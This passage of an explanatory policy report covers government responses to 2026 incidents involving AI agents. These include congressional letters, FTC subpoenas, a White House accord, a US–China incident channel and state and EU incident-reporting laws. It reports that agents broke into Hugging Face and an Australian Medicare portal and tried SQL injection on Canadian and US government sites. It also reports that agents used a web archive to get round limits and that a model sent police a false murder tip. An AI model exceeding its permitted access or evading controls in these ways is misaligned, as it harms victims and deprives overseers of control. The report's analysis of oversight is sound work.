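Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for letting the tests continue after it knew its agents were misbehaving. He drew on the outside review, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the reviewers did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's own chronology supports him better, since it includes warnings the company missed from May onwards. But according to the chronology, the leaders responsible did not understand that the agents were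 communicating. If true, this weakens the charge that OpenAI was knowingly reckless but does little to show that it was careful.

Hawley also accused OpenAI of redacting important details, especially about the persistent internal model, which he said was involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity and which the reviewers could not query. The reviewers had said that OpenAI acknowledged any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Both statements can be true, since acknowledging a redaction doesn't give Hawley the missing information. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley also asked who is liable when an AI system goes rogue, which OpenAI can't settle by releasing documents.

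Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to Altman on the same day with seven questions and a deadline of 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website, and asked why the company had not disclosed this. He was also worried about the next investigation, because OpenAI had acknowledged that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable, and safety researchers had warned that technical changes to how it reasons could make a repeat of the July inquiry harder. This concern is serious because the outside reviewers had relied heavily on the agents' reasoning logs, and even a company that wanted to answer Congress fully might have less to hand over next time. Blumenthal used the point to argue for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would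 require independent audits.

According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to what they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. This was only a request, like the call to publish the logs, but it seems more practical because a cybersecurity agency can look for other victims without making anything public.

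The law did not require a reply to any of these letters. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena and seek enforcement if the recipient refuses, and lying to a committee's investigation can be a crime. But Casar, Blumenthal and Van Hollen, as members of the minority, could not issue a subpoena on their own. OpenAI responded publicly to the senators by saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. It is unclear whether the company answered Hawley by 1 October, or whether he followed up with a hearing or a subpoena.

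### The Sanders–Casar bill and the November election

In the same week, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill that would ban the development and deployment of "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had established safety rules. Casar was to sponsor the House version. The bill would apply to every developer in the country, including those whose agents had not been involved in any break-ins.

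Its prospects looked poor. ABC News reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and that Congress did little to follow up. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly. Mother Jones reports that most AI regulation bills have not had a committee vote, and sees Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to public hostility towards the industry. The magazine published that judgement within days of his letter, so it was predicting what he would do.

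IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that Democrats are set to take control of both chambers of Congress in January, following the November election. The party that controls a chamber chooses its committee chairs, who largely decide which hearings to hold and whether to pursue subpoenas. Hawley would lose his chairmanship, and the Democrats who complained about unanswered letters would have colleagues who could compel replies.

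The election helps the bill much less, because the president can veto legislation and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. In 2027, a Democratic Congress could therefore learn much more about the incidents, but it could not legislate about them unless enough Republicans joined in or the president changed his mind. A duty to report incidents would have a better chance than a pause, since Trump's own advisers are considering such a duty.

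### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports. Two weeks later, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it can issue without first going to a judge. A company can object to a demand, but if it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to.

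Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The demands cover past safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the FTC also plans to make senior executives testify under oath. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that demands to third parties will follow. The FTC may therefore get much of what Casar and Hawley asked for, but it generally has to keep such material confidential while it investigates, so the public may not see it for some time.

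Its legal basis is consumer protection. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used this power against firms that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data. The statute defines an unfair practice as one that causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The incidents don't fit this definition well, because Hugging Face is a company and Services Australia is a foreign government agency, and neither was an ordinary customer whom OpenAI had failed to protect. Deception may be easier to argue. If a developer told customers that its models were under control while its staff were recording escapes, its advertising would be evidence of deception, which would explain the interest in marketing materials.

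The investigation is still in its evidence-gathering stage. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*, citing Bloomberg, reports that past FTC cases over computer security breaches have led to billions of dollars in settlements, but that investigations can also end without legal action. The demands don't order either company to change how it tests its agents.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suggested in September that a developer should be responsible for the harm when a security test it gives its agents leads to a hack. He has since also become one of the leaders of the president's AI task force. His appointment could help the task force, which otherwise has no obvious way to force a company to do anything. It also means the official investigating OpenAI and Anthropic helps run a group whose stated purpose is to keep the American industry in the lead. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and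 Anthropic following safety failures* says the group seems aimed more at that goal than at regulation.

### From "hoax" to accord

In mid-September, Trump spoke by phone to a technology conference in Los Angeles after Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put him on speaker. He told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He also said "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK, but that this did not mean stopping an industry. He was dismissing broad warnings about AI's dangers, which had grown louder after an Anthropic researcher resigned, rather than denying that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

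He appeared to think existing law could deal with the incidents themselves. In a post that MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes, he promised not to hinder the industry's growth and wrote that the government would look for "BAD" with the criminal and civil justice system it already had. On this view, a new statute is unnecessary because hacking is already illegal and injured parties can already sue.

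On 29 September, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the one-page document commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits" to check that their models act as intended. These include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which comes close to describing the July attack.

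Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Nobody has pointed to a penalty for a company that breaks the accord. An outside audit could still be useful, because a board can't easily ignore a written record of a problem. Its value depends on who picks the auditor and what the auditor may see. Much of the argument in Congress was about what METR and Redwood Research had not been able to examine.

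Trump also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), and it places no duty on developers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

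On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions under him, so he has experience of regulating with legal powers. The vice-chairs are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office.

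The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, a few weeks into the new Congress. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter covers whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the job carried. Lori Trahan, one of the two representatives behind the Great American AI Act draft, objected that the Force lacked the congressional authorisation needed to make its strategy last.

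Its first test came within the week, on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed incidents that it had discovered in late September. In one, a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In others, agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department web form. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their spam and had not passed it to investigators, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

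The Force declared that it was "not optional" for companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the Force also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the affected parties and the public, and said it would not tolerate late notification. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that administration officials described this as a requirement.

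The reporting requirement does not seem to have been binding. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios and the Anadolu news agency, notes that the Force named no sanction and no way of checking compliance. Eight days later, in an interview summarised in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said the visa case showed why the Force was *considering* mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory.

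The statement may still have had some effect. Clayton said the Force had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. A company that wants government contracts, and wants officials to be receptive to its views on regulation, has good reason to comply with such a call from the head of US intelligence, whether or not the law requires it. But this pressure works best when the government already knows about an incident, and the Force knew about this one because Anthropic had told it.

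The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, in mid-October. RedState, a conservative site sympathetic to the administration, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Members set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

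The members met again on 12 November to discuss how to get critical industries, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services, to report AI-driven attacks. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, they considered ways for these industries to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

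A bank that reports an attack may not know whose agent was responsible, just as Hugging Face did not in July. In that case, only a report from the agent's developer could give the government that information, and by the time of the meeting the administration had not announced any legal requirement for developers to report.

### The argument over binding rules

The administration argues mainly that the United States is in a race. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Kupor has argued that slowing American development would not stop an adversary from continuing. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* shows that Kupor does not think self-policing is enough. He wants companies to test their products before release and report problems to the government. He also wants outside auditors to report to boards, and officials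 to be able to verify what they are told. He thinks product-liability and corporate law already provide some of the means to hold developers accountable.

This position has some merit apart from national rivalry. The incidents came in quick succession and differed from one another. If Congress had drafted a statute in August around sandbox escapes, it might not have covered an agent filling in visa forms. Clayton points to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. Much of what governments know also came from voluntary disclosure, including the Medicare breach and the false tip and visa applications from Anthropic's models. If the first companies to come forward had faced heavy penalties, others might have looked less hard for incidents of their own.

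The critics answer that a voluntary system depends on a company's willingness to disclose an incident when doing so would hurt it most. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, urged Congress in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) to act before a worse incident forced it to. Events since then support the critics' worry. CNA reports that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach is one example. These cases show that two of the signatories disclosed incidents late when the choice was theirs, but no accord was in force then, so they don't prove that companies will break the new promises.

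The race is a strong argument against a pause of the kind Sanders and Casar propose, but a weak one against a duty to report. A developer that must tell an agency within days that its agent has broken into something can keep training its models in the meantime. The main harm is to its reputation. The companies themselves do not seem to think rules would ruin them. On the day Hawley wrote to Altman, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that these would include testing standards, independent assessments and incident-reporting rules. A large company may favour rules it has helped to write and can afford more easily than its rivals. Even so, it is harder to claim that binding rules as such would cripple the industry when a leading developer is asking for them.

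Public opinion leans towards the critics. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. The poll does not show how they wanted the government to do so, since someone could hold both views and still prefer audits to a statute.

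### Which measures bind anyone

The position in mid-November 2026 was as follows.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from members of Congress | Nobody | Nothing, unless a committee issues a subpoena |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Nobody unless Congress enacts it | As announced, a ban on "superintelligent AI" and a pause on advanced AI |
| FTC civil investigative demands | OpenAI and Anthropic | Documents, and testimony if the FTC demands it; a court can enforce both |
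| White House accord | Nobody in law | Nothing; six companies promised controls and audits |
| Executive Order 14434 | Federal agencies | The use of "Super Intelligence" in official writing |
| Super Intelligence Force's statement of 9 October | Nobody, on the evidence so far | Nothing evident; the Force named no penalty |
| Federal guidance of October on control incidents | Nobody | Nothing; the practices are voluntary |
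| Existing criminal and liability law | Developers, like everyone else | Punishment or damages after the event, if someone brings and wins a case |

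## How do governments warn each other?

A company in California can run an AI agent on rented computers in Ireland, the agent can break into a hospital's server in Kenya, and the regulator with the strongest powers over the model may be in Brussels. No treaty requires any of these governments to warn the others, as one does for nuclear accidents. The developer's home government may be the first to hear of the incident, but it may never hear of it, because the US federal government does not seem to require developers to report incidents. Australia learned of its Medicare breach directly from OpenAI.

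### The attempts on Canadian and US websites

On 28 May and 9 June 2026, what appeared to be AI agents searched the website of Library and Archives Canada, a federal institution, for records of Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911. Of their 899 requests, 13 carried attacks. According to RTVI's *Канадский госсайт пытались взломать ИИ-агенты* (2026), three of the 13 were attempts at SQL injection, typing database commands into a search field in the hope that the site will run them. All of them failed, and the site returned a blank record page.

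Transluce, an American non-profit research lab, found the requests because the agents had sent them through Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive, which made such requests public by default. Transluce suspects that the agents used the archive to get around limits set by their developer or by the sites they wanted to read. The evidence was therefore in Portugal, although the attack was on a Canadian site and probably came from an American company's agents.

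Transluce also described an attempted breach at the US Department of Education. On 17 June, a day before the Medicare breach in US time, agents sent more than 200,000 requests, including a simple SQL injection, to a service that collects civil-rights data from schools. Their search matched a task in a test of how well models find information online, so they were probably looking for an answer and had not been told to hack anything. Transluce also saw agents collect large amounts of data, without hacking methods, from websites of the White House, the Navy, the justice and commerce departments and several states. It found no sign that agents had reached non-public information in any of these cases.

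BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reports that Transluce told the Canadian government on Monday 28 September, four months after the first hacking attempt. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a public statement the next day, and Transluce published its findings on the Wednesday. It is unclear when anyone told the US government about the attempt on the Department of Education.

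The Canadian centre said there was no indication "at this time" that government systems had been compromised, and it was checking the reports with other parts of government. Its parent agency, the Communications Security Establishment, added that public websites receive requests like these all the time, according to BetaKit's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026). Canada went public much faster than Australia had, but its case was easier because it had no security flaw to fix and a research group was about to publish anyway.

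The remark about routine requests is fair, and it shows why a government can't rely on its own logs for a warning. Even if someone at the library had noticed 13 odd requests in June, nothing about them would have suggested that an AI agent was out of control. The requests look significant only alongside the attempt in Washington and the successful break-in in Australia. Nobody in any of the three governments could see all three incidents, but the developer could have if it had been looking.

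Transluce does not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, but it says the tactics match earlier activity, from around the same time, that it did attribute to the company. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) reports that the evidence across the attempts points to agents from both Google and OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. It said the reports were about models "attempting to access publicly available information", which is true of the divorce records but leaves out the SQL injection.

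Before the library case became public, a spokesperson for Canada's innovation department said the government was following the Australian breach "closely". Global News' *Canada watching OpenAI’s Australia hack ‘closely,’ officials say* (2026) also reports that the department had just held a public consultation on AI transparency, which covered the oversight of AI agents and incidents. The consultation closed on 23 September, five days before Canada heard that agents had tried to hack one of its sites.

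### Channels between allies

Most warnings so far have gone from companies to victims. OpenAI's count of more than 100 notified organisations doesn't show how many governments know, since a notified private firm may not tell its government. Separate notices are also less useful than one list, because someone with the whole list could look for a flaw that several victims share.

National cyber agencies are the obvious choice to hold that list. The American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies already work together through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and have jointly urged organisations to strengthen their defences against AI-driven attacks, according to BetaKit. Chatham House, a London think-tank on international affairs, cites the response to WannaCry, the malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017, as a case where technical experts could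 work together outside the constraints of national politics and normal diplomacy. These links are better suited to dealing with the break-in itself than to finding out why an AI agent did it or whether other copies of the agent are still running.

Chatham House proposes that the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, host rapid-response teams, starting among allies that already share intelligence. The institutes already test models jointly, and their agreements with the leading developers give them access that other public bodies lack. But an institute can only warn its partners about what it knows, and Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach late. Expanding the network's mandate would achieve little unless each government also involved its institute from the start of an incident.

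The UN Security Council also held a briefing on AI in September 2026. Chatham House thinks large multilateral forums in general can agree on a common vocabulary and show political will but move too slowly for an emergency, which is probably true of the Council as well.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China have much less reason than allies do to believe each other when one says an intrusion was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure.

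At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for such cases. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both texts. In the American text, they agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and in the Chinese text, "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's text doesn't use it, a difference that is probably cosmetic. Both texts also announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November" in the White House version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

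More importantly, neither passage says what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. The specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would lead to many calls about trivial events, but with a high one, officials would be using the line for the first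 time in the middle of a crisis.

Triolo also notes that each government would first need a system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Until the United States has one, it can tell Beijing only what its companies choose to disclose or what others have found.

The channel does not seem to be working yet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in remarks released on 11 November, said it was still under development. He said it would give prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models, but gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets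 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This was not an announcement that the channel was open, and there is no public report that anyone has used it. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, over Chinese objections.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have already accepted a duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow announced the accident on 28 April, after staff at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it came into force a month later.

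The duty to notify applies when an accident at a reactor, or in another listed activity, releases or is likely to release radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. It covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, including those run by private companies. The state must immediately notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that are or may be physically affected. It must give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. As the information becomes available, it must also report the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and any protective measures outside the site. The convention sets no penalty for failing to notify. The duty doesn't cover accidents with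 nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

Some of this would carry over to AI with little change. Every party must name a contact point that is available around the clock. That would have avoided the day and a half that OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox, although a state would have had to send the message. Under the convention, governments also report the *assumed* cause, so they can't wait until they understand the accident. OpenAI explained its silence towards Australia by saying it was waiting to understand what had happened. A sender can also mark information as confidential, which an AI warning would often need, since a description of the flaw an agent used would also show other intruders how to get in.

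The nuclear convention's trigger would be harder to copy, because control incidents still have no agreed scale of severity. A state can at least measure a release of radiation, even though the convention doesn't define "radiological safety significance". It would also be harder to work out whom to warn. Wind and rivers carry fallout to neighbouring countries first, but an AI agent can reach a server on any continent, and only its logs show where it went. An AI convention would therefore probably need a central body to receive the first notice before anyone knows which countries are affected, and no such body exists. Governments also license and inspect nuclear plants, so they usually learn of an accident early, whereas a training run in California has no comparable inspector.

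The most important difference, though, is how easily other countries can find out. The Soviet government could not have hidden Chernobyl for long, because its neighbours had instruments that detected the fallout. A government in that position loses little by telling them first. An agent's requests look like ordinary web traffic, and a government that expects nobody to notice them has far less reason to warn other countries. Canada learned of the requests it had received only because a Portuguese archive happened to leave them in public view.

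### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House argues that governments should draft their agreements now and sign them when there is political will. It concludes from past cases that crises rarely produce new mechanisms and usually push governments to adopt ones that had already been proposed. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before enough countries wanted it, which made the eventual agreement quicker.

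Such a draft needs a fixed core in which states have already agreed on the main obligations, the wording, implementation and, in general terms, compliance. The rest should come in modules, so that governments can fit it to the sector and the kind of crisis, and amend it later. Enforcement should rely on existing bodies. States can put off the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty they give up, until they decide whether the agreement enters into force. International organisations could also prepare their own protocols without a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital technology office write one for cross-border AI incidents.

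Kigali shows that a draft saves negotiating time, but HFCs are a slow problem, so it is weak evidence about emergencies. The nuclear convention is better evidence. States agreed on it within five months of Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985. But those guidelines were in place when the reactor exploded, and Moscow still kept quiet for two days. A draft prepared in advance helps governments that want to agree on a duty to report, but it doesn't make an embarrassed government report an accident.

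The main objection to all of these schemes is that warnings reveal sensitive information. A government that warns another state discloses that a company under its jurisdiction lost control of an AI system, roughly what that system can do, and perhaps how its agencies found out. Chatham House acknowledges that governments as well as companies have strong incentives against being transparent about AI capabilities. The problem is worse between rivals. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese ministry's systems through an unknown flaw, a frank warning would lead Beijing to fix the flaw, which American intelligence might prefer to leave open. Triolo told VOA that the US–China channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

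A first notice can give the time of the incident, the system reached and the fact that the agent has stopped, without revealing the model's inner workings or its full logs. Allies may accept such a notice on trust, but a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same message, so a suspicious recipient will want the logs. Rivals have the strongest incentive to explain when the damage is visible and the other side might retaliate, as when an agent disrupts a hospital or a power grid. If an agent has read some files without being detected, its home government can wait to see whether anyone notices, and the warning is more likely to come from the developer or from outsiders such as Transluce.

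## What must developers report, to whom and how fast?

Three American states and the European Union have laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. The EU's and California's laws already applied when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, while New York's and Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027. The four laws set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach 29 days after writing it up. But the state laws define an incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophe, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach to California. At the federal level, US developers have only voluntary guidance on notifying the government.

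### The four laws

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a "frontier developer" must report any "critical safety incident" involving its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duty extends to models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was using the one behind the Medicare breach. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

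- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

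A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

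The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed so much before it was finalized that older summaries are unreliable. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline, but Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators cut this to 72 hours. They also extended the duty to incidents that a company only reasonably believes have occurred. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred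 or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Its definition of a critical safety incident appears to follow California's too.

Illinois modelled its SB 315 on these two laws. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must report within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* adds that the most urgent cases have a 24-hour deadline and that developers must undergo independent audits.

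Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the European market, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers "high-risk" systems. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment.

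Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The specific deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies have up to 15 days to report other incidents. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), after the first report the company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60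 days after that.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers; summaries differ on whether smaller ones are included |
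| Trigger | Serious incident: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights rules. The code adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident: death, injury, catastrophe, or deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Appears to match California's; a reasonable belief is enough | Appears to follow California's and New York's |
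| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar authority in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or a similar authority in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or a similar authority in urgent cases |
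| Confidentiality | The AI Office must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Probably similar to the other two states |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

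Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported the New York penalties when Hochul first signed the act, and the Illinois penalties come from *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The American penalties are small for companies of this size. The largest fine California could impose for one unreported incident would pay for about two days of OpenAI's search through its old test runs. Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have the same duty to report in California but face no civil penalty if they fail to do so.

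SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promises in its framework to report more than the law requires could therefore be fined for failing to do so, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises modest.

The public will learn little from the state reports. California's emergency office and attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but even those copies may have trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. New York's equivalent starts in 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.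 It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported any of the 2026 incidents to California.

### The Medicare breach under each deadline

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If each rule had applied to the breach and the reporting period had started on 12 August, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Last day to report | Days before OpenAI's email |
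|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

The 24-hour and two-day rules would have set deadlines of 13 and 14 August, but they apply only to a danger to life or a disruption of critical infrastructure, and the portal kept running. All the deadlines in the table would have passed before Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive in early September.

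New York's reporting period might have started before 12 August, because OpenAI's staff presumably had grounds for a "reasonable belief" before they finished writing the case up. That wording matters when a company wants more facts before it speaks, as OpenAI did. In California, a company still working out what had happened could argue that it had not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident, whereas in New York it would have to report first and investigate afterwards. The EU code's series of updates also suits a company that still lacks facts. After a first notice on 17 August, OpenAI would have owed the AI Office an update by 14 September, four days after it wrote to Services Australia.

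However, none of these notices would have gone to Services Australia. The reports go to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. The bodies to which California may forward a report don't include foreign governments or private victims. A California official who received a report on time, on 27 August, could at most have passed it to the US federal government, and someone there would then have had to contact the Australian government. A duty to notify the affected party would have helped more than any of the four deadlines.

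### Would the breach have counted?

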